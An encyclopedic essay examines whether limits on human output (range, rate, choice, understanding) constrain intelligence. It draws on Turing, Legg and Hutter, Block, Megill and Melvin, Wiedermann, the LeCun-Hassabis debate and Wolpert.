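# Does the range of human behaviour limit how intelligent a mind can be?

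## What it would mean for behaviour to limit intelligence

Other people can learn what a person thinks only through bodily movements such as speech, writing, gestures and manual work. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this narrow range of behaviour also limits how intelligent a mind can be, and about whether another kind of mind could produce things that humans cannot. A chess master, for example, can move any piece to any square and so is physically able to play the best move in every position, but no human always does.

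A best move does exist, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) describes how to find it in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. A player would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each side takes its best option at every turn. He judges this calculation infeasible in practice, so players and programs can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Tic-tac-toe, his simpler example, has optimal strategies that are easy to learn, and nobody can behave more intelligently in that game than a player who has learnt one. The hand movements are about equally easy in the two games, but the games differ in how hard it is to pick the right one.

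### Output, repertoire and string

An output is anything a mind does that others can observe. For a person, that means movements, speech and writing; for a machine, it may mean text or the signals that control a motor. A repertoire is the full set of outputs that a given kind of body and brain can produce.

The human repertoire is larger than the record of what humans have done. Megill and Melvin (2014) distinguish the two in *Computability and Human Symbolic Output*. At any moment in history, people have written down only a finite number of sentences, equations and musical scores, but the set they could write is almost certainly infinite. It includes enormous sums that nobody will ever bother to write down.

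Those sentences, equations and scores are all strings. A string is a finite sequence of characters, considered apart from who wrote it or what it means. The score of a Brandenburg concerto is a string, as Megill and Melvin point out, although it makes no sense to call it true or false. The list of moves in a chess game is also a string. The idea is useful because it lets us compare what humans and machines produce in the same terms. If a novelist and a program produce the same characters in the same order, they have produced the same string, whatever went on inside them.

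### Four kinds of limit

Suppose that someone dictates an output to a person step by step, and that the person has all the time in the world. Some outputs stay out of reach even then. No one can sing the note of a dog whistle, however good the coaching. That is a range limit: it puts an output beyond humans even with unlimited time and exact instructions. (Anyone can blow the whistle, of course. Whether the note is then the person's own output depends partly on how much weight one gives to basic actions, the things people do directly, such as moving a finger.)

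A rate limit is a different kind of limit, which restricts how much a human can produce per second or in a lifetime. For example, no one could copy out every book in a town library by hand, because although each line is easy to copy, there are too many of them.

A choice limit is one where a human can produce an output once told it, but cannot find it unaided. For example, anyone who has a neighbour's wifi password can type it in a few seconds, but a visitor without it may try all evening and fail. The chess master also faces a choice limit, since a perfect player could remove it by telling the master which moves to make.

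The fourth kind, an understanding limit, would mean that humans could not understand some outputs even after being given them. A dog, similarly, can carry a newspaper home but will never understand the news, even if its owner reads it aloud. A page in a foreign language would not count, because a person could learn the language.

One output can exceed several human limits at once. A person could copy any single line of a correct proof a hundred billion lines long, but could not copy the whole proof in a lifetime, would probably never have found it, and might not be able to follow it.

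Writers who disagree about what humans can do often have different limits in mind. One may say that a person could write down any proof a machine can write, and another may reply that no person would ever have thought of it. The first is denying a range limit and the second is asserting a choice limit, so both may be right. A single author can also move between limits as his assumptions change. Hutter considers a simulated society that runs much faster than the human world. If its members were not much more intelligent than humans, which he thinks unlikely, people could record events there and understand them by playing them back in slow motion. The obstacle would then be rate. Elsewhere in the paper he suggests that such a society might come to look like noise to outsiders, in which case slow motion would not help.

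### Intelligence as success

Whether any of these limits also limits intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and experts have never agreed on a definition. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) collects dozens, which include getting better over time, processing information properly in a complex environment, and making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The distinction that matters for a question about output is whether a definition is based on how well a mind performs or on the process it uses.

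In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gave the best-known definition of intelligence in terms of success: it measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. Legg and Hutter based their definition on what ten others, mostly from psychologists, had in common. Each concerned an individual dealing with an environment, where some kind of success mattered, and the emphasis on learning implied that the individual could not know the environment fully in advance.

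Legg and Hutter then expressed the phrase mathematically. At each step, the agent sends its environment a symbol from a finite set, the action space, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. To get a single score, they add up the agent's expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Their measure of simplicity is based on the Turing machine.

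A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or carrying one symbol, and a device that scans one square at a time. The device is in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table of rules determines what the device does for each combination of state and scanned symbol, including which symbol it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives a two-state example that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. In state one the device writes 0, steps right and enters state two. In state two it writes 1, steps right and returns to state one. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, arrived at the model by analysing a person calculating on squared paper, with a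 finite stock of symbols, a finite number of states of mind and a limit on how much the eye can take in at once. Most computer scientists accept that some Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can.

A Turing machine can play perfect chess because it has unlimited time and tape. An immortal clerk with unlimited paper could too, by following the same rules by hand. The choice limit in chess therefore applies only to players with finite time.

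Legg and Hutter take the complexity of an environment to be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over the environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since it excels in one complicated environment and is useless elsewhere. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Where humans fall is unknown. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score all that high compared with some learning programs, given how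 much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments and justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. Different weights would change the scores, but each score would still depend on what the agent does.

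### How an output limit lowers the score

In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player's reward depends directly on its output. The player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action space consists of the guesses 0, 1 and 2. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round.

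Three kinds of limit can lower the player's winnings in this game. A range limit might prevent the player from ever saying "one". The best remaining guess is right a quarter of the time, so the average drops to 25 cents. A rate limit might let the player answer only every second toss, which also halves the winnings. A choice limit can matter when the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in 18 per cent. A player who never notices the bias and keeps guessing "one" earns an average of 18 cents a round, but could have earned 81 cents by guessing "two".

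The last case also suggests that a small repertoire doesn't imply low intelligence. Three possible answers are enough to distinguish a good player from a poor one, because the two differ mostly in which answer they give and when.

A limit on understanding matters to this measure only to the extent that it affects measurable performance. Legg and Hutter make this point in reply to the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system might seem intelligent without understanding anything.

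### Intelligence as an inner process

Many philosophers think that answer is too simple. The classic case against it is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues, using an imaginary machine, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

Block starts from all the strings of sentences that a typist could type within an hour, a very large but finite number. A large, well-funded team finds and records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. When someone types a sentence to the machine, it searches for the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Such a machine could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long typed conversation.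 According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of each clever reply beforehand.

He makes the same point with chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Jones escapes the choice limit because the grandmasters supply his moves.

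Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent runs on a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, whereas Legg and Hutter want a scale of intelligence. Block also does not require minds to work as human minds do. He would count Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent, as long as their behaviour does not come from something like his table.

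How much a limit on output matters depends on which definition of intelligence is used. If a mathematician becomes completely paralysed, her score on Legg and Hutter's measure falls to whatever an agent earns by doing nothing. Under a definition based on inner process, she may be exactly as intelligent as before. Block says that intelligent people who are paralysed keep the capacity to respond sensibly and lack only the means to exercise it. His machine is the reverse case, because it produces plenty of sensible output with no thought behind it.

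If intelligence is defined as an inner process, a limit on output can matter only indirectly. It may hide intelligence from observers. Legg and Hutter themselves allow that an agent that never acts might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", though nobody could tell. A limit on output may also stunt the process itself, if a mind has to act to learn.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, output matters more than Block allowed, because a thinker and a lookup table would have to differ somewhere in their verbal output.

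### Three views

There are three broad, competing views of how far these limits reach. One is that humans could in principle produce any text, including anything a machine writes. Megill and Melvin defend the converse, that a Turing machine could produce any string a human could. Another view is that human minds cover only a small part of the range of possible minds, and that there may be ideas no human would think of or could understand. The third, held by supporters of embodiment, is that a mind depends on its body and the world that body acts in, so a different body would make for a different mind.

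## The view that humans could in principle produce any text

Anyone who can write each character of an alphabet can write any finite string in that alphabet, given enough time, because they can write the first character and then add one more at a time until the string is complete. They don't need to understand the string. Someone who knows no Hungarian can copy out a Hungarian novel letter by letter, and could copy a machine's proof in the same way.

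People could also write texts that use unfamiliar characters. Turing limited his calculating person to a finite stock of symbols because, among infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. He thought this restriction mattered little, since a sequence of symbols can replace a single new one, as the figures 1 and 7 do in 17. A person could therefore write a text in a script of ten thousand unfamiliar characters by numbering the characters and writing down the numbers. Pictures and sound recordings can become text in the same way, since a computer file is a string of 0s and 1s. The argument covers only text, though, since a person who could write out a recording of a dog whistle digit by digit still couldn't sing the note.

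The writer could produce any finite text without an original to copy, by writing every string of one character, then every string of two characters, and so on. But with 26 letters and a space there are about 206 trillion strings of just ten characters, and writing them all at one a second would take her 6.5 million years. She also wouldn't know which ones to keep. So her range is unlimited in principle, but her ability to choose among the texts is severely limited.

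### Running a program by hand

A stronger version of the view is that a person could also work out anything a machine can, by following its program with pencil and paper. Turing's model supports this, because each operation of his machine is small enough to do by hand.

Turing broke down anything larger into steps of this size. For example, a reader can recognise Theorem 12 at a glance, but not Theorem 157767733443477. To be sure of finding the right theorem, the reader has to compare the number on the page with the number they are looking for, figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil. Turing also showed how to do without the calculator's "state of mind". He imagined someone who does only one step at a sitting, writes a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note, and then leaves and forgets the work. The note and the symbols on the paper contain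 everything needed to continue, so a different person could do each sitting.

The person also doesn't have to learn a new skill for each program. Turing's universal machine imitates another machine by reading that machine's rules from its tape. He also showed how to code a table of rules as a single number. His four-line table for printing 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever becomes the 47-digit number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Anyone who can follow the universal machine's table can run any program written out for them. The definition of an algorithm that Rapaport (1998) gives his computer science students likewise requires it to be unambiguous "for the computer or human who will execute it".

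*Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes Turing's later remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", can produce the effect of a computing machine. According to the paper, Turing added that this discipline of following rules is not enough by itself to produce intelligence.

Carrying out a program by hand is also very slow. A language model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does roughly a trillion operations to write a single word or part of a word. A clerk doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to do the same. The actual time would be longer, since many of the operations multiply numbers several digits long.

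The clerk would also make mistakes. Turing (1950) observed that if a man pretended to be a machine, his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give him away at once. A clerk who makes one mistake in every ten thousand steps would make a hundred million in a trillion steps. Checking each step several times would remove nearly all of them but add many thousands of years.

Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* estimates that a person working by hand is probably a quadrillion times slower than a machine. At that rate, one second of the machine's work would take the person about 32 million years. The title refers to Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

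A better program can sometimes save the clerk a great deal of work. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, or nearly twelve days at one a second. Multiplying a million by a million and one, then halving the result, gives the same answer in two operations. Foresight Institute argues that such savings must have a limit. Otherwise, a man shuffling cards in a room could eventually run an advanced AI in real time, which is clearly impossible.

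### Megill and Melvin's three sets

Megill and Melvin compare three sets of strings. The actual set contains the strings that humans have produced so far, the possible set contains those that humans could produce, and the machine set contains every string that a Turing machine could produce. They want to show that the machine set includes everything in the other two.

To show that the actual set is finite, they number the minutes in which humans have produced strings, starting with the earliest. Each minute's number is finite, so only finitely many of these minutes have passed by any given time. Since strings take time to produce, people have produced only finitely many of them. This would always be true even if humanity lasted for ever, just as every whole number is finite although the whole numbers never end.

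They then use the standard result that every finite set is computable, which means that an algorithm can tell whether any given string belongs to the set. The algorithm compares the string with each entry in a complete list, and outputs 1 if it finds a match or 0 if it reaches the end without finding one. A Turing machine could also print the list, so the machine set contains everything that humans have written so far.

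The possible set is harder to deal with, because it is infinite and nobody could list it completely. Megill and Melvin first argue that nobody could ever exhibit a counterexample, which would be a string that no Turing machine could produce. If someone wrote such a string on a chalkboard, it would belong to the actual set. But a Turing machine can produce every string in the actual set, so it could produce this one too.

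The remaining strings are those that people could write but never will. If somebody had written any one of them, it would have been in the set of strings people actually write, and a machine could have produced it. Megill and Melvin conclude that a Turing machine could produce any particular string that a human could. They apply this to the complaint that computers lack creativity, since novels, poems and musical scores are all strings. They also infer that a program could, at least in theory, match the mathematician Gauss "theorem for theorem".

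### What the argument leaves out

The conclusion is true, but it is weaker than those applications suggest. Every finite set is computable, including the set of strings that cats have typed by walking across keyboards, and the same would be true of the complete writings of any other species. So nothing about intelligence follows from finiteness. A program that produces all of Gauss's theorems might simply contain a list of them. In that case Gauss would have done all the mathematics, just as the programmers did all the thinking for Block's conversation machine.

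A program can exist even if nobody can find it. For example, nobody knows whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa. One very short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so one of them prints the right answer, but astronomers can't tell which.

The extension to the possible set has a different weakness. It considers each string separately, and a result about each string may not hold for an infinite set as a whole. Turing gave an example in 1936. Some machines print figures for ever, while others eventually stop printing. Turing defined an endless sequence of 0s and 1s in which the nth figure is 1 if n is the code number of a machine that prints figures for ever, and 0 if it isn't. He proved that no machine can print this sequence. Yet some machine prints exactly its first thousand figures, if necessary by having a separate rule for each one. Turing thought it possible that people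 could calculate any given stretch of the sequence, "but not by a uniform process", because after a while they would need an essentially new method to get any further. Megill and Melvin leave open whether the possible set is computable as a whole.

This affects one of Megill and Melvin's main targets, an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules that covers enough arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Lucas and Penrose argue that humans can see that such a sentence is true, so no machine can equal a human mathematician. Megill and Melvin reply that a Turing machine can produce any sentence that a human can. But Lucas and Penrose are asking whether a single machine could establish everything that mathematicians can, and finding, for each sentence, a machine that prints it doesn't settle that. Lucas and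 Penrose's argument may well fail for other reasons.

Megill and Melvin also argue in only one direction, showing that machines can match human strings but not that humans can match machine strings. A limit on human range would require a machine string that humans could not match. The copying argument rules this out, because a person with enough time can write down whatever a machine prints. If both use the same alphabet, they can produce the same texts, namely every finite string.

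But a four-year-old who can press every key on a keyboard could also produce any text, given the same unlimited time. The child and Tolstoy differ in which strings they write and what they write them in reply to. A list of possible strings doesn't contain that information, because it includes every good and bad answer without matching them to questions. Megill and Melvin decline to conclude that Turing machines are equal to the human mind, partly because some human thoughts might not convert into symbols.

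### What "in principle" still claims

The science fiction writer Greg Egan draws a bolder conclusion from the same facts about computers. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar, and believes that humans with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien civilisation had to tell them.

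The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument. He doubts that future AI will be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, because there is "a ceiling to computational expressive power". Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he argues that faster minds could at most create a history that humans would have to play back in extreme slow motion. Egan's and Aaronson's claims are about understanding, so they go well beyond the example of the clerk, who can run a program correctly for 32,000 years without learning what it is about.

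According to Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the idea that human intelligence is special comes from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person following a definite method can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Yampolskiy points out that the thesis makes a human equivalent to a universal machine only if the human has infinite resources. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes brains as approximate Turing machines.

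In a later paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that people will in practice fail to understand some explanations from a superintelligent system, even if they would understand them given infinite time. He compares people to finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory. A finite automaton can't check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets if the row is longer than its states can count. The comparison isn't quite fair to people, since every computer ever built also has finite memory. A clerk and a data centre differ in memory size and speed rather than in kind, though a large enough difference can determine whether a task gets finished.

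"In principle" here means setting aside death, boredom, mistakes and shortages of paper, while keeping the fact that people can follow a rule and write down the result. On those terms, the view establishes that no text is physically beyond human writers and that no program contains a step a person couldn't carry out. If a machine writes something that no human ever would, the explanation must be a limit on how fast people can write or on what they choose to write. This doesn't settle whether copying a text or calculating it by hand amounts to doing what its author did.

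A reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan* gave an example of how much this view leaves out. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware and could both output any legal move, yet Rybka played about 400 points better on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. With that gap, the stronger player can expect to score about ten of every eleven game points.

### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

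Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist, also thinks that humans and machines face the same ultimate limits, but he rejects the classical Turing machine as a model of the mind. *A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) starts from computationalism, the belief that thinking is a kind of computation. A classical Turing machine receives all its input at the start and carries nothing over from one run to the next. People, by contrast, take in new information as they go, respond to changes around them and pass on what they learn to later generations. Wiedermann also treats people and their equipment as a single cognitive system, such as an astronomer with the Hubble telescope.

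He warns against a mistake that is easy to make about hand simulation. A Turing machine can model a bacterium, but that doesn't give the bacterium the power of a Turing machine. Likewise, a brain has no endless tape. (A clerk with an endless supply of paper does have one, which is why the clerk needs the paper.)

Wiedermann's own model is a Turing machine that reads an endless stream of input and can also receive "advice", an extra string from outside. The advice may depend on how many symbols the machine has read, but not on which symbols they were, and it need not be something a program could compute.

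Advice of this sort can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every program. For programs of, say, a hundred characters, the advice is the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs it alongside the program being tested. If the advice program stops while the other is still running, the other will never stop.

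Wiedermann infers that cognitive systems can in general do more than Turing machines, and that they form infinite hierarchies. Human-level intelligence is somewhere within these hierarchies, with infinitely many levels above it. He argues against superintelligence despite these higher levels, and his case rests on placing the human level no higher than a class of problems called Σ₂.

The definition of Σ₂ is in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). A set A of whole numbers belongs to the class if there is a computable relation S such that

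k ∈ A ⇔ ∃k₁ ∀k₂ S(k, k₁, k₂)

In words, k is in A exactly when there is some number k₁ such that S holds for every number k₂. The halting problem needs only the "there is" part, because program k halts if there is a step at which it stops. Whether a program prints only finitely many figures needs both parts, because there must be a step such that the program prints nothing at every later step.

Wiedermann uses the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard such problems are. The task is to find the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. The record is 47,176,870 steps for five states and more than 10²⁸⁷⁹ for six. The answers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, so even exponential growth in computing power would not keep up. He concludes that artificial systems will never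 solve problems that humans cannot solve even in principle, but will solve the others much faster and more reliably than humans.

The premise about advice is hard to accept as a description of real minds. *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) identifies five ways in which an interactive system could compute more than a Turing machine. In each, the algorithm, its initial information, its environment, or the timing or space of its communication already contains something that no Turing machine can compute. Exchanging messages with the world isn't enough on its own. Wiedermann concedes that his proof shows only that suitable advice exists, and that nobody knows a realistic way to get it, which is also the problem facing the astronomer wondering about Europa.

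Wiedermann's Σ₂ ceiling is a thesis, not a theorem. It relies partly on Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide problems at that level. Even if the ceiling holds for people, it doesn't automatically hold for machines, since Wiedermann's hierarchies continue above it. He extends it to machines by denying that future AI will discover any principle that takes it past the limits of existing models of computation. That is plausible, but it makes much of the earlier formalism unnecessary, because if neither people nor machines can obtain non-computable advice, the ordinary limits of Turing machines apply to both.

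The result also depends on Wiedermann's definition of superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle. An immortal clerk could play perfect chess, so a machine that played it at normal speed would not count as superintelligent for that alone, even though no living player would ever beat it.

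## The view that human minds cover a small part of what is possible

On this view, the human mind is one of a great many possible minds, and some of the others could do things that no human would ever think of. A mind with limited time and memory learns some things easily and others hardly at all, and there may be ideas it cannot form. People who hold this view can accept that an immortal clerk could copy out any text and work through any program by hand, because they are interested in minds that have these limits.

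### The space of possible minds

*The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, gave this view its usual image. Sloman proposed a space with many gaps in it, where systems differ from one another in several separate ways. He rejected both a single line dividing things with minds from things without and a smooth scale running from thermostats up to people. A thermostat represents its surroundings only as a quantity, whereas a person can also build descriptions that have parts, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Systems also differ in whether they do one thing at a time or many at once. Most of these differences are a matter of which features a system has, rather than how much of something it has.

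Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses Sloman's phrase for a space that contains every animal mind, any extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. He mainly wants to know where in this space consciousness occurs, and he suspects that human-level intelligence doesn't require it. He also thinks that features found together in humans could occur separately in a machine, which might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. His earlier essay, *Conscious Exotica*, used just two dimensions, how humanlike a being's behaviour is and how much capacity it has for consciousness.

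Sloman and Shanahan chose different dimensions for different purposes, and there is no agreed list. That makes it hard to say how much of the space of possible minds humans occupy.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence has no neutral measure either. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they see no neutral way to sort and weight the vast number of possible goals and environments. One set of weights might give a machine a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable set might give it a very different score. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, Legg and Hutter's formula is one of many reasonable choices.

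Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject the common picture in which AI progresses from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who noticed that chatbots of the Llama 2 generation far exceeded people in some ways and fell well short in others. Such a machine could keep improving without ever resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". For example, a program that labels photographs may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They cite experiments suggesting that such programs often respond, quite consistently, to features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

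Some minds can still be ranked even if intelligence isn't a single scale. If one mind does better than another at every goal in every environment, it scores higher however those goals and environments are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. This prediction about engineering could turn out false even if intelligence has as many dimensions as they think.

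### LeCun's count

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. As an example, he said that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports these remarks and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect".

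Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that brains come close to this. He also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example, finding it impressive that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

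LeCun answered on X with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each one as either on or off. A visual task is then a yes-or-no question about the pattern of fibres, such as whether a cat is in view. A function here is a complete set of answers, one for every possible pattern.

Two fibres can form four patterns: both off, both on, or either one on alone. Each pattern can have the answer yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 functions. Ten fibres give 1,024 patterns, and the number of functions already has 309 digits. In general, n fibres give 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions, so for a million fibres the number of functions is

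2^(2^1,000,000)

LeCun then estimated how many of these functions a brain could compute. He assumed 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and allowed 32 bits to record the state of each one. A complete description of the brain's wiring then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Two brains with identical wiring would compute the same function, so the number of functions cannot exceed the number of possible descriptions, which is

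2^(3.2 × 10^15)

Written out, this number would have about a quadrillion digits. The total number of functions has so many digits that the count of them is itself 301,030 digits long. The share that a brain could compute is therefore practically zero, and LeCun concluded that humans are ridiculously specialised. He accepted, however, that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could in theory compute whatever a computer can.

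### What the count shows

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives much the same result for any mind. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have 2^(10^80) possible settings, and its share of the functions would still be practically zero. A honeybee's share is also practically zero. Because the measure gives nearly the same result for both, it can't be used to show how far above humans another mind could be.

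The reason is that nearly all of these functions have no pattern. Any function can be specified by its full table of answers, which has 2^1,000,000 entries. Some functions also have a short description, such as "yes if more than half the fibres are on", but there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. For every thousand functions, there is less than one string of 0s and 1s that is at least eleven digits shorter than the full table. The tables of the other functions are like lists of coin tosses. No physical system could store such a list, and it's hard to see what use it would be.

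The "no free lunch" theorem, which both sides mention, is a similar result about learning. Imagine a learner that has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for a billion patterns and must guess the answer for a new one. Of all the functions that fit those billion answers, exactly half give yes for the new pattern and half give no, so averaged over all of them, no learner does better than a coin toss. A learner can do well only by expecting some functions more than others, and it will do badly where those expectations are wrong.

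LeCun gave a better example in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a fixed random order. Neighbouring points in a scene would then reach widely separated parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, though his confidence comes from anatomy, since nobody has tried the experiment.

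The scrambled signal would still contain everything in the original picture. A computer could restore the picture using a list, about 2.5 megabytes in size, of where each fibre belongs. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer wouldn't need the list, because the order of the inputs makes no difference to how well it learns. If LeCun is right about the child, a machine could learn this task and a human brain could not, even though the task has plenty of pattern in it. Examples like this are better evidence of the limits of human minds than the huge number is.

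In the same interview he suggests that there may be many patterns of this sort that people never notice. People normally know only a few numbers about a container of gas, such as its pressure and temperature, although a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. The molecules might or might not be moving in some highly structured way that people are "not wired to perceive".

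### The reply to Hassabis

LeCun and three co-authors returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take the first to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and the second, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because people's finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

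Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better than him is no longer particularly difficult. They would like AI researchers to stop aiming at generality and instead build systems that quickly learn to outdo people at important tasks, including useful ones that people can't do at all.

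Hassabis and LeCun could both be right about the brain, because much of their disagreement is about which limits to count when calling a mind "general". Hassabis sets aside limits of time and memory, and without them people can learn a great deal. LeCun thinks those limits determine what kind of mind it is.

Chess is better evidence than the count for the view that human minds cover a small part of what is possible. It is full of patterns, and people have studied it for centuries, yet it turned out to be possible to play much better than the best of them. Other activities have to be checked case by case, since tic-tac-toe, for example, leaves no room to improve on the best human play.

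### Wolpert on finite strings

David Wolpert, who helped to prove the no free lunch theorem, raises a more radical worry in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He wonders whether humans lack something as basic as the idea of asking a question, and will never notice that they lack it. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand any question, or even that idea. Such a limit differs from being unable to discover a particular fact. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question.

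One of Wolpert's reasons is evolutionary. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the African savanna. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, for example. If fully understanding the physical world takes some ability that was useless on the savanna, we should expect to lack it, unless it came as a side effect of something useful. Wolpert suspects that books and computers have extended our old abilities without adding new ones.

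Wolpert adds a statistical argument. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none of them could fully understand physical reality. Under a rule that goes back to Laplace, if something has held in all n cases so far, the chance that it will hold in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this is crude. Another problem is that none of those species developed physics either, so the same rule would wrongly make it almost certain that humans have no physics.

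Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of mathematics. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols. Every other mathematical statement is also a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Ordinary conversation has the same form, and so do physical theories, because physicists express them in mathematics. Some writers think it very lucky that human language suits the laws of nature. Wolpert compares them to an ant that can describe the world only in pheromone trails and marvels at having exactly the right tool.

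Wolpert tries to imagine what humans, like the ant, might be missing. There could be proofs with infinitely many steps, or proofs that run continuously, like a curve, instead of step by step. Logicians study infinitely long sentences, but they use finite sentences to define and reason about them. Wolpert takes this to mean that they can refer to such things without really understanding them.

Finite strings cannot describe everything. All the finite strings in a language can go into one endless list, with the shortest first. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no endless list can include every real number, that is, every number with a decimal expansion, whether or not it ends. So there are more real numbers than descriptions, and most real numbers have no description of their own.

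It is less clear whether this matters for understanding the world, since no measurement has ever produced a number with infinitely many digits. The comparison with ants also somewhat understates what strings can express. A person could describe an ant's trails in writing, giving the place, chemical and strength of each mark to any precision, but an ant couldn't lay a trail that stated Cantor's theorem. Wolpert could answer that people would naturally think well of their own medium, and he accepts that nobody can settle the matter with current ways of reasoning.

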